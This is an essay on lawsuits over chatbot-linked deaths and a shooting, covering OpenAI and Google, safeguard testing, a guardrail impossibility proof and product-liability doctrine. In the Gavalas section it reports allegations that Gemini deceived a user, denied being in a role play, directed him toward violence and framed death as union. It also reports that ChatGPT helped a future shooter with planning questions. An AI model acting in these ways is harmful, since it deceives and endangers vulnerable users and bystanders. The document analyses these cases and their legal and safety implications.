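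If risk rises with the length of a conversation, an average failure rate can hide how high the risk is for users like Adam, who sent more than 300 messages on some days. Suppose that each of a chatbot's first 100 replies has a one-in-100,000 chance of being dangerous, and each later reply has a one-in-1,000 chance. A conversation of ten replies has a one-in-10,000 chance of including a dangerous one, and a conversation of 600 replies has a chance of about 39%. But if only one conversation in 10,000 is that long and the rest have ten replies, the average over all conversations is 1.4 in 10,000.

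The Raines argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a way that could not reveal the problem. By their reading, a technical report that OpenAI released with its next model, GPT-5, shows that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm category when testers asked single questions, and 73.5% when they held conversations of several turns. The second set of questions may also have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop, but a company that expects long conversations still has to test its model in them.

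The Raines also call the weakening a "distraction" from what they see as the main defect, the loss of the refusal rule, and note that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam no warning even at the start. The weakening may still be their best argument under the consumer expectations test. Few jurors have views on how a language model should work, but most would expect a safety feature to last through ordinary use, as they would expect a car's brakes to work as well at the end of a long drive as at the beginning.

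OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. The following February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

### Turning the percentages into people

OpenAI's most detailed figures also date from October 2025. The company estimated the share of weekly users who show signs of a crisis, then tested its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. Software graded most of the replies against guidelines OpenAI had written with clinicians. Clinicians graded the replies in a separate comparison with GPT-4o.

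| OpenAI's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users | People whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| 0.07% of weekly users | People who show possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| 77%, rising to 91% | Replies that met the guidelines in more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, for an earlier and an updated GPT-5 |
| 27%, rising to 92% | The same for hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems |
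| 52% fewer | Undesired replies about suicide and self-harm from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, in the clinicians' judgment |

In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If the October shares still held, about 1.35 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. These people were at risk, but most of them may have received good replies. The weekly numbers can't be summed over a year, because many of the same people will appear repeatedly.

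We cannot estimate how many suicidal people ChatGPT fails each week by applying the share of test replies that fell short, 9%, to the 1.35 million, which would give about 120,000. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, so its models should do better in ordinary ones. A reply can also miss the guidelines without being dangerous, such as when it expresses concern but leaves out a crisis line. But a person in crisis may receive hundreds of replies, and one terrible reply may be enough to do harm.

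The number of people who receive a dangerous reply is therefore unknown. OpenAI's published figures are consistent with one in 1,000 of those planning suicide receiving such a reply, which would be 1,350 people a week, or with one in 100,000, which would be about 14.

The step from dangerous replies to injuries is just as uncertain. In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week who had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT "still died". He assumed that about a tenth of the world's suicides would be among ChatGPT's users, since about a tenth of the world's people used it. The Raines treat his estimate as an admission of an epidemic, but the same arithmetic would give 1,500 deaths a week among the users of any equally popular product, including a harmless one. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT endangered or how many it helped.

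Measuring the failure rate would require clinicians to judge the replies in a random sample of real conversations with people at risk. OpenAI has the conversations. Measuring the injuries would also require finding out what happened to those people afterwards and comparing them with similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

### Evidence of care and evidence of knowledge

OpenAI's figures help it in a negligence case because the company measured a danger, consulted clinicians and reduced the number of bad replies. Daily Journal reports that OpenAI had already claimed in an August 2025 post that GPT-5 gave more than 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses to mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A careful company would do this work, and a company that had never looked for the danger would be in a worse position.

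The same figures help the plaintiffs prove foreseeability. OpenAI can hardly call a suicidal user an unusual case if it estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of planning suicide. The figures also support a failure-to-warn claim, which depends on what the company knew. But OpenAI published them six months after Adam died, so they may not show what it knew before his death. In its August post, the company wrote that it had learned "over time" about the weakening in long conversations, without saying when. Its internal records from before April 2025 would show what it knew by then.

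OpenAI cut the share of substandard replies from 23% to 9% within three months of GPT-5's launch. This helps plaintiffs because it shows that the improvement didn't require a scientific breakthrough. Under the risk-utility test, a jury would also have to weigh the harm against any loss of usefulness to other users. Altman wrote in October 2025 that restrictions OpenAI had adopted for mental health reasons made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without mental health problems.

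Plaintiffs should not rely too heavily on the 52% figure to show that a safer design would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Although the figure is just over half, halving the number of undesired replies does not halve the number of deaths. Someone who received 40 dangerous replies from GPT-4o might have received 20 from the updated GPT-5, and 20 may be more than enough to cause the injury. Causation is easier to argue for a safeguard that ends or escalates the conversation, because it needs to work only once.

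### Whether a later model can prove an earlier defect

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after Adam's death. The Raines would like to show it to a jury as proof that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot. The law of evidence limits this kind of argument because judges worry that companies will put off repairs if a repair can be used to prove fault.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defective design. They may use it for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes its feasibility. California is more permissive. In Ault v. International Harvester, a 1974 case over a vehicle that plunged into a canyon, the manufacturer had switched its gearboxes from aluminum to iron after the accident. The Supreme Court of California let the jury hear about the switch,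 holding that the state's ban applies to negligence but not to strict liability. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous and invite more lawsuits just to keep evidence from one injured person.

Juries in the two courts may therefore hear different evidence. In the coordinated California cases, the judge would probably let plaintiffs use GPT-5 to support their strict liability claims but instruct jurors to ignore it when they consider negligence. In Lyons, the federal rule would normally apply, and OpenAI would have to choose between conceding that a safer model was feasible and letting the jury see how much better GPT-5 performed. Many federal courts also treat a company's later tests as separate from the repair, so OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o might be admissible even if its scores for GPT-5 are not.

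*Ault*'s reasoning applies less well to publishing measurements than to making repairs. OpenAI has strong reasons to keep improving ChatGPT whatever the courts allow as evidence. It has much weaker reasons to tell the public how often the previous model failed. *Barker*'s burden of proof gives a company some reason to measure failures, since it can hardly meet that burden without measurements, but does not require the company to publish them before somebody sues.

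Even if a jury hears about GPT-5, the plaintiffs have to show that its improvements were possible earlier. OpenAI could say that the improvements depended on research it had not yet done when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The older refusal rule matters so much to the Raines because OpenAI adopted it in 2022, so it can't be dismissed as a later measure or as technically out of reach. OpenAI can still argue that the rule was narrower than the family says, or that it served distressed people badly.

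The timing is different for people harmed after August 2025. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available after it released GPT-5. If GPT-4o injured someone during that period, GPT-5 was a safer design that OpenAI was already selling, so Rule 407 would not exclude evidence of it as a later repair.

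## Gavalas v. Google: an imperfect model or a defective one

OpenAI has published test scores and estimates for ChatGPT, but Google gave no figures when it first had to respond to a death linked to its chatbot, Gemini. It said that AI models are not perfect, which is true of every language model. If that were a complete defense, no family could win a case over a rare harmful answer.

### What Joel Gavalas alleges

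Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, worked with his father, Joel, in the family's debt relief business. In August 2025, during a difficult divorce, he began using Gemini for shopping, writing and travel plans. He often talked to it through Gemini Live, a voice feature designed to detect a user's emotions and respond in kind.

*Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) details what Joel alleges happened next. Jonathan came to call the chatbot Xia, and it told him that federal agents were watching his house. When he sent it a photo of an SUV's license plate, Gemini replied that it had checked the plate and that the agents had followed him home. On September 29 he drove to a site near Miami International Airport with knives and tactical gear. Gemini had instructed him to destroy a truck and leave no witnesses, but the truck never came. He died by suicide on October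 2, after Gemini had described death as a way for them to be together.

Joel sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in San Jose, California, on March 4, 2026. His lawyer, Jay Edelson, also represents the Raines. The claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligence, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google sued for Gemini's alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026).

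Joel's lawyers wrote that "this was not a malfunction" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love*). They allege that Google designed Gemini to stay in character whatever happened, to keep users through emotional dependence, and to treat a user's distress as material for a story. Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims* reports that they also call the harm "entirely foreseeable".

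This theory has to explain why so few other people ended up outside an airport with knives, since every user of that version of Gemini had the same design. One explanation is that Gemini rarely starts to present itself as a conscious being in love, and whether it does might depend on chance and the user's state of mind. Once it has started, its tendency to stay in character may keep the story going for weeks. Joel's case is strongest on how long the story continued, because Google could have built in ways to end it.

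A fairly weak safeguard might have been enough. If it had a 10% chance each day of ending the story for good, the chance of the story lasting 40 days would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. The hard part is ending it for good. Google says Gemini told Jonathan many times to call a crisis hotline, but the story continued.

Google could test whether the replies were typical of the design, if it has kept the model and its settings. In August Jonathan asked Gemini whether they were role-playing. By Joel's account, it told him they were not and called the question a "classic dissociation response". Engineers could restore the conversation up to that question and sample the next reply 10,000 times. If Gemini denied the role play in 9,000 samples, the denial was the design's normal output, but if it did so in only three, Jonathan had received an extremely rare reply, at least for that point in the conversation.

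### Google's statement and its motion

In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google wrote that its models generally do well in such difficult conversations, but added, "Unfortunately AI models are not perfect." It also said that Gemini had made clear to Jonathan that it was an AI. A spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role play.

The role-play explanation may hurt Google's defense more than it helps. Joel alleges that Gemini was built to stay in character, and a man who has to ask whether he is in a role play can no longer tell. If Gemini admitted being an AI on some days and denied the role play on others, both sides are describing the same transcript accurately.

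O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* that Edelson said "not perfect" might do as a reply to someone who had received a bad recipe for kung pao chicken. His point is legally sound because both *Barker* and *Wheels* take account of how serious a failure is, so a failure rate that is fine for recipes may be far too high when failures can lead to suicide.

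In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, on different grounds from those in its press statement. Its lawyers argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuited to product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). They contended that the allegations about Gemini's design are really complaints about what it said. They also warned that applying rules for tangible products to ideas raises "difficult" First Amendment questions, according to MLex's summary of the motion in *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). The motion appears to have still been pending in early December 2026.

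Judge Conway partly addressed the argument about ideas in Garcia, when she separated an app's design from its expression. The argument about changing outputs is more distinctive. Google designed and released a set of probabilities, which stay the same for any given conversation until Google changes the model or its settings. Google is right that nobody can inspect an answer before the software samples it, but the probabilities can be tested by sampling many answers, just as a die can be tested for loading by rolling it many times.

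The motion is also hard to reconcile with the press statement. When Google says that Gemini generally performs well, it treats Gemini as a machine whose performance can be good or bad. If Gemini's answers are only ideas, there is no performance to measure. Google may argue both, since defendants often plead alternatives, but by claiming that Gemini performs well it concedes that a failure rate is meaningful.

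### The imperfection defense at its strongest

Google has not turned its remark into a full legal argument. A good lawyer could build one along these lines:

1. A dangerous product is not necessarily a defective one, because the law does not make a company liable for a design merely because some risk remains.
2. Every language model that can hold an open conversation has some chance of giving a harmful reply, however careful its maker is.
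3. Given enough conversations, even the best available model will therefore injure somebody.
4. An injury is thus to be expected whether the model is well designed or badly designed.
5. So an injury does not, by itself, show that the design is defective.

The argument is sound, and a large user base makes it stronger. Suppose a good model injures 10 people per billion conversations and a bad one injures 1,000. After a billion conversations, both companies will almost certainly face a lawsuit. Because lawsuits are brought over injuries in either case, a judge who knows only that somebody was hurt can't tell the good model from the bad one. The total number of injuries would distinguish them, but no single family knows that number.

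This conclusion refutes the view that one death proves a defect, but it does not show that Gemini was the good model. Google would need a rate of harmful outputs to show that, and the word "generally" does not provide one. Joseph Miller, who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Chow that Google's safety framework for Gemini 2.5, the version Jonathan used, included no testing for manipulation or psychosis. If Miller is right, Google had little basis for saying how well that model performed in conversations like Jonathan's.

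Google's statement links to one evaluation, in which Angelo reports that Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. Because Gemini 3 is a later model, the result is not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, and it suggests that Google could build something safer within months. Rule 407 would normally keep Gemini 3 out of evidence unless Google disputed that a safer design was feasible. Google can therefore safely say that no model is perfect, but the jury may hear about Gemini 3 if Google says that no model could have been better.

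### What the guardrail proof covers

The second premise gained some apparent mathematical support in November 2026, when Amer, Kinczel and Long's *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proved that no filter can enforce every possible rule about a language model's outputs without mistakes.

In their terms, a policy is any set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that takes the user's prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. A perfect guard blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted. Doing only one of these is easy, since a guard that blocks every output never passes a forbidden one.

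A policy is "decidable" if some program can take any output and always finish with the right verdict. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable because the program only has to search for them. The theorem is that if a model can produce every finite string of text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

If a program can decide the policy, that program can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with a perfect guard can use it to decide whether the policy allows a given string. They try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces the string, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any string. Then they check whether the guard blocks it. This procedure always ends with the right verdict, so an undecidable policy cannot have a perfect guard.

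Some realistic-sounding policies are undecidable. Take a rule against producing any program that deletes a user's files. A program could run a calculation first and delete the files only if the calculation ends. A guard that classified all such programs correctly could determine whether any calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. For a policy like this, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

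None of this sets a minimum error rate, because infinitely many outputs can have a tiny total probability. Amer and colleagues show this with a construction. For any pattern of use and any small number δ, such as one in a billion, some finite list of outputs accounts for all but a fraction δ of what the model produces. A guard could store the correct verdict for each output on the list and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and the chance that it blocked a harmless one would be less than δ. Nobody has a practical way to compile such a list, but its existence shows that a guard can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still almost never make an error in use.

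The theorem's assumptions are also far from matching Jonathan's case. A chatbot that stops at a maximum length has only finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect guard always exists in principle, though finding or running it might be infeasible. Google also needed a rule about the effect of words on a person. The nearest result in the paper concerns an imaginary recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. The paper states that this result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

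The sampling tests by Angell and colleagues support the second premise better than the theorem does, since all five models sometimes gave harmful answers. But a lawyer who cites those tests to show that every model fails also shows that some models fail far more often than others.

Amer and colleagues call it a "moral failure" to use the impossibility of perfection to escape responsibility. They advise writing a rule about an output's meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. For Gemini, that would mean deciding how often it may feed the delusions of a user who already shows signs of them, rather than relying on an average across all users that includes ordinary questions about shopping.

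### A better design instead of a perfect one

Joel does not have to show that Google could have built a perfect chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives ten dangerous replies per million conversations and a feasible change would cut that to four. Even if Google proves that nobody can reach zero, that defense covers at most the remaining four. The lawsuit is about the six that the change would have prevented.

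Joel wants a court order requiring Google to add safety features around suicide, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. An obvious one would be for Gemini to stop playing any character when a user asks whether the conversation is real. Gemini would have to recognize a fairly plain question, which is much easier than judging how every sentence is likely to affect every reader.

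Google could also act on its own warnings. According to the complaint, as Chow reports it, Jonathan's messages about violence and self-harm set off 38 "sensitive query" flags, but Google never restricted his account or intervened. Angelo quotes the lawyers as also claiming that "no self-harm detection was triggered", which is hard to reconcile with the flags unless they only labeled messages. Google didn't need a perfect detector to respond to the flags it already had. They would be weaker evidence that it should have intervened if ordinary users set off flags at a similar rate, and Google is in the best position to know whether they do.

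Another possible safer design is the version of Gemini that Google offered before August 2025, when it made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Chow that this change may have contributed to Jonathan's death, because safeguards seem to grow more fragile as conversations get longer. If she is right, the design Google had just replaced was safer, and Google could hardly call it infeasible.

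All of these changes would have drawbacks. A character that kept stepping out of the story would annoy people who use Gemini for interactive fiction, and memory saves users from repeating themselves. A jury could decide that the design's benefits were worth the risk, but under *Barker*'s second test, Google would have to prove that they were.

The court may first have to choose between California law and the law of Florida, where Jonathan lived and died. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to make plaintiffs prove a reasonable alternative design, so Joel could avoid that requirement in either state. He would still be wise to offer an alternative design, because jurors who have heard that no model is perfect will want to know what Google should have done differently.

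### The exploding bottle

Some plaintiffs can win without identifying what was wrong with a product, because the accident itself is good evidence of a defect. The best-known example is Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co., which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1944. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving Coca-Cola bottles from their case to a restaurant refrigerator when the fourth exploded in her hand and cut it deeply. Another employee threw away the pieces, so no expert could examine them.

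The court upheld the verdict for Escola anyway. A carefully handled bottle doesn't usually explode unless the bottler was careless, and she had given enough evidence that nobody damaged this one after delivery. The jury could therefore infer that the company had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought negligence was a needlessly roundabout way to reach it. He wanted makers to pay for injuries from defective products whether or not anyone had been careless, partly because a maker can insure against the cost and spread it among its customers. The court adopted this rule, known as strict liability, in 1963.

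Section 3 of the Third Restatement turned the inference in *Escola* into a rule about defects, often called the malfunction doctrine. A jury may infer that a product was defective, without proof of any specific defect, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. The plaintiff doesn't have to say whether the defect was in the design or in the manufacture. The Institute's example is a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight.

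This flexibility suits a chatbot, whose bad answers don't clearly belong to either category. The second condition is also easier to examine than it was for the bottle, because a transcript survives and would show whether Jonathan asked for a spy story or Gemini introduced one.

The imperfection defense applies to the first condition. Sound bottles almost never explode, so an explosion is strong evidence that the bottle was defective. If well-designed chatbots also encourage suicide on very rare occasions, a single instance is weaker evidence of a defect, and how much weaker depends on the conversation. A good model could produce one terrible sentence in an otherwise careful exchange. Weeks of confirming a user's delusions, including claiming to have checked a license plate and telling the user to destroy a truck, would suggest a defect much more strongly.

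If Joel could show a malfunction, he might not need to describe a safer Gemini. His lawyers denied that Gemini malfunctioned, presumably because calling it a malfunction would make the death sound like an accident that could happen to any company. Federal procedure lets plaintiffs plead inconsistent theories, so his lawyers could still add a malfunction claim as a fallback.

### Geistfeld and the perfection tax

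Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the malfunction doctrine goes wrong when courts apply it to AI safeguards. Judges may take notice, because he is also the Reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for artificial intelligence, and the Institute's Restatements shaped much of the law in these cases. But Geistfeld's argument is his own, and a Reporter's draft becomes the Institute's position only after its Council and members approve it.

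He starts from the Third Restatement, which defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design. Because nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, the Restatement likewise treats a malfunction as a failure to do what the maker manifestly intended.

That works for an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate when sensors register certain physical triggers. If a crash doesn't produce those triggers and a passenger is hurt, the airbag has still done what its maker intended, so it has not malfunctioned. The passenger can argue that the maker chose the triggers badly, but that is a claim about design.

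Geistfeld thinks AI safeguards are different because developers usually define them by a result, such as "filter harmful content". A filter that lets harmful content through has therefore departed from its maker's intention, even if the company designed it well and the failure was unavoidable. Each miss is a malfunction for which the company is strictly liable. A company that never installed a filter has no such intention to depart from, so it avoids this extra liability, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safeguards.

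Some invented numbers show how the tax could work. Suppose two companies' chatbots would each injure 1,000 people a year without a filter. The first company has no filter, so the injured can sue only over its design. They win one case in 20, so the company pays for 50 injuries. The second company adds a filter that prevents 900 of the injuries. If each of the remaining 100 counts as a malfunction, it pays for all 100, twice as many as it would have paid for without the filter.

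The example depends heavily on the first company losing only one case in 20. A cheap filter that prevents 90% of injuries is about the best alternative design a plaintiff could point to, so that company ought to lose many more of its cases. Once it loses more than one in ten, leaving out the filter costs more than installing it. The tax is a bigger worry for weak or experimental safeguards, which companies often have to start with. A company whose filter prevents only 100 of the 1,000 injuries would pay for the other 900, while a rival without the filter would face a much less persuasive design claim.

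Geistfeld's account of intention is also open to dispute. Engineers choose a filter's threshold knowing that a stricter one will catch more dangerous replies but cause more over-refusal. If the design calls for catching 95% of dangerous replies, the ones the filter misses are within the specification. A court could decide that the maker intended either the goal of blocking dangerous replies or the threshold it chose. A company that wanted to avoid the tax could openly state its expected error rate, much as Amer and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

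Google has not done that for Gemini. It says Gemini "is designed to not encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm", which describes an outcome with no threshold. If a court took that sentence as the intended design, nearly everything Joel alleges would depart from it, and the sentence, which is Google's best public defense of its safeguards, would help prove a malfunction.

### Warnings, children and bystanders

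Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A. Building on research by fellow torts scholar Michael Green, Geistfeld argues that its drafters were creating a kind of warranty within tort law, although lawyers widely assume they were thinking of manufacturing defects. This warranty protects people when a product malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. On this view, a court should compare a safeguard's performance with what consumers expected of it and ignore the maker's blueprint. Consumers adequately warned of an inherent danger do not expect a filter to remove it completely, so a single failure is not necessarily a malfunction, and the perfection tax disappears.

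This would give Google a version of the imperfection defense, but only if it had given an adequate warning. Someone who knows that a filter misses one dangerous reply in 1,000 can be said to expect that rate, and a filter that misses 50 in 1,000 falls short of that expectation. As under comment k, a general notice about mistakes would not be enough, although courts have given weight to such disclaimers in defamation cases such as Walters v. OpenAI.

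If warnings determined whether a design was defective, a company could also reduce its liability by writing a franker warning instead of improving its filter. The Third Restatement guards against this by requiring a safer design, where one is reasonable, even if the product carries a warning. An expectations test for chatbots would need a similar rule.

Unlike the label on a medicine bottle, a chatbot can undermine its own warning. Google maintains that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI. His father alleges that it also told him that their bond was the only real thing and that his doubts were a symptom. Jonathan's expectations would have come from the whole conversation. The warning was a small part of it and, if his father is right, Gemini's other messages undermined it.

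Children are a further difficulty. On November 4, 2026, a North Carolina family sued Google over their 13-year-old daughter, who had exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, many about anxiety, depression and suicide methods, as Love (2026) reports in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*. According to her lawyers' page, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), she never went looking for Gemini, which appeared one day in Google Search on her school laptop. Even an excellent warning would have gone to a child who could not weigh it, and her parents learned of the conversations only months later.

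A court could instead ask what an informed parent would expect. But most parents would expect software on a school laptop never to help a child plan her death, and would be unlikely to accept a stated failure rate. For products that children use, the expectations test might therefore bring back something close to the perfection tax.

Bystanders never receive a warning. If a truck had arrived near the Miami airport on September 29, its driver would have had no expectations about Gemini. Section 402A expressly left open whether it protected anyone besides users and consumers. California extended strict liability to bystanders in 1969, in Elmore v. American Motors, reasoning that they deserve at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect a product or choose a better one. On that reasoning, nothing Google told Jonathan could reduce what it owed the driver. A court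 could ask what the public expects of a chatbot that other people use, or weigh the design's risks against its benefits, a test that doesn't depend on whether anyone accepted the danger.

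## The Florida State University shooting: what a developer must foresee

No bystanders were hurt in Gavalas because no truck came to the site near the Miami airport. On April 17, 2025, a gunman at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee killed two people and wounded six, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Survivors and a widow are suing OpenAI because Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, had talked with ChatGPT for months beforehand. They don't need to have used ChatGPT themselves, because Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what Ikner planned, which is probably true but may not be enough to win the case.

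### The lawsuits and the conversations

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Madison Askins, a wounded bystander, filed her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Askins, 2026) on July 14. Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* names the same defendants in the same court. Reese Gourley, a wounded student, sued in August and wants punitive damages, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Florida has also sued OpenAI, as the Florida Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*.

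Askins alleges that Ikner told ChatGPT about his loneliness and depression and discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings. When Ikner uploaded photographs of guns, ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. It also answered his questions about what makes a shooting national news and when the student union was busy. On the day of the attack, it described how the country would react to a mass shooting at FSU. It had advised him to seek therapy and had twice given him a suicide hotline number.

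Court records show more than 16,000 interactions over about 18 months, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* (2026). Many concerned homework, exercise and dating. Most of the answers Askins objects to would also look harmless if read one at a time.

Askins argues that ChatGPT's design fails both the consumer expectations test and the risk-utility test. She lists 16 feasible safeguards, and the one that best fits the facts of her case is a check for danger signs that accumulate across conversations. ChatGPT already had a memory feature that carried personal details from one conversation to the next, so OpenAI can't easily argue that it had no way to connect signs from separate conversations.

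She also claims that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting, which is her weakest claim because it requires actual knowledge of the plan. She says the chat logs gave OpenAI that knowledge, but storing the logs doesn't show that anyone at the company read them.

### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" using information widely available online and did not encourage harm. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known of the shooter's plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it sought dismissal of three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's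 *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The motions were apparently still undecided in early December.

To argue that ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs can cite Garcia, in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida separated an app's design from the ideas it expresses. That distinction partly helps both sides, because the lack of a check across conversations looks like design and an explanation of how a gun works looks like content.

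The argument about factual information is OpenAI's best, because a law that made publishers pay whenever a criminal learned something from them would deter the publication of many ordinary books. Courts have allowed such claims in extreme cases. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), the Fourth Circuit let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it meant to help murderers. Nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted to help Ikner. Joshi responds that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

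A librarian can readily tell a stranger when a building is busy, but she should hesitate if the same person has spent the morning asking her about guns and school shootings. OpenAI's software was in the librarian's position because it had the user's earlier questions, which a book's author never hears.

### Predicting some attacks and predicting this one

OpenAI may be able to predict that attacks will happen even if it can't predict any particular one. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and each has a one-in-10-million chance of using it to plan a mass shooting in a given year. The company should expect ten such users that year, and the chance that there will be none is about one in 22,000.

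Finding those ten is much harder. Suppose a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Only about one flag in 10,000 would be right, so a company that reported every flag to the police would do a great deal of harm.

Whether OpenAI's ignorance of the plan is a defense therefore depends on what the plaintiffs say it should have done. OpenAI had to identify Ikner before it could warn the police about him. But it could have designed ChatGPT to stop explaining guns to users who keep asking about school shootings while knowing only that some such users would be dangerous. The September motion, as Law360 summarizes it, is a much stronger response to the claim about warning than to the claim about design.

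Human reviewers can improve on the detector. Askins alleges that OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten users whose conversations involved extreme violence, and decided not to report most of them. One of the ten, she says, later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. That proportion is alarming, and it suggests that a company can narrow millions of users to a list short enough to investigate. But the meeting came after the FSU shooting, as Askins acknowledges, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI could detect in April.

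### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Tort law doesn't usually require a defendant to foresee an accident in detail. In Moran v. Fabergé (1975), a teenager poured Fabergé's cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flare burned her friend. The company argued that nobody could have expected this. Maryland's highest court restored the jury's verdict against the company, because Fabergé only had to foresee that its flammable cologne might come close to a flame.

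Florida courts consider foreseeability twice, first in deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care and again in deciding proximate cause. In McCain v. Florida Power Corp. (1992), where a man operating a trenching machine hit an underground electric cable, the Supreme Court of Florida held that a duty arises when a defendant's conduct creates a general "zone of risk". For proximate cause, courts look at what actually happened and decide whether an injury of that sort was a likely result or a freak event. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact way the injury came about.

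OpenAI's inability to predict Ikner's attack is therefore a weak argument in the first inquiry. It is a stronger argument in the second, where the court considers this shooting and how much ChatGPT contributed to it.

The plaintiffs also can't rely on the number of users alone, because under *Wheels* a few extreme cases among many users don't make a misuse foreseeable. They need evidence, such as OpenAI's own rules and tests, that violent planning was a recognized use of chatbots.

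### When somebody else commits the crime

A deliberate crime by another person often breaks the chain of causation, but not when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. In Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car (1977), Avis had allegedly left a car with its key in the ignition in an area where car theft was common. A thief took the car and injured another driver. The Supreme Court of Florida let the injured driver sue Avis because theft was the obvious danger of leaving the key in the car.

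The duty to protect strangers is narrower when the defendant merely fails to stop someone else from harming them. California's Supreme Court held in Tarasoff v. Regents (1976) that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused to follow Tarasoff in Boynton v. Burglass (1991), partly because psychiatrists are poor at predicting violence. If a psychiatrist who had treated Ikner would have owed the FSU victims no warning under Boynton, it is hard to see why a chatbot company would have owed them one.

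Askins has two ways around this. One is to argue that OpenAI voluntarily took on the job of reviewing dangerous conversations and did it badly. Her evidence for the review system is an OpenAI web page from August 2025, four months after the shooting. The theory would also penalize companies for monitoring at all, much like Geistfeld's perfection tax.

Askins's other theory is negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone who is likely to misuse it. In Kitchen v. K-Mart (1997), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. But the K-Mart clerk dealt with the customer in person, while Askins would have to persuade a court that OpenAI should have known what was in one user's messages.

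Causation makes Askins's case harder. A report to the police was probably the measure most likely to have prevented the shooting, but OpenAI would have had to predict that Ikner was a threat. It could have refused to discuss guns with any user who showed several danger signs without making that prediction, but Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere. Askins alleges that he could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, which is hard to believe because he already had the guns and knew the campus. A better argument is that months of friendly attention from ChatGPT strengthened his resolve, although that is hard to prove.

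### Other makers and other people's crimes

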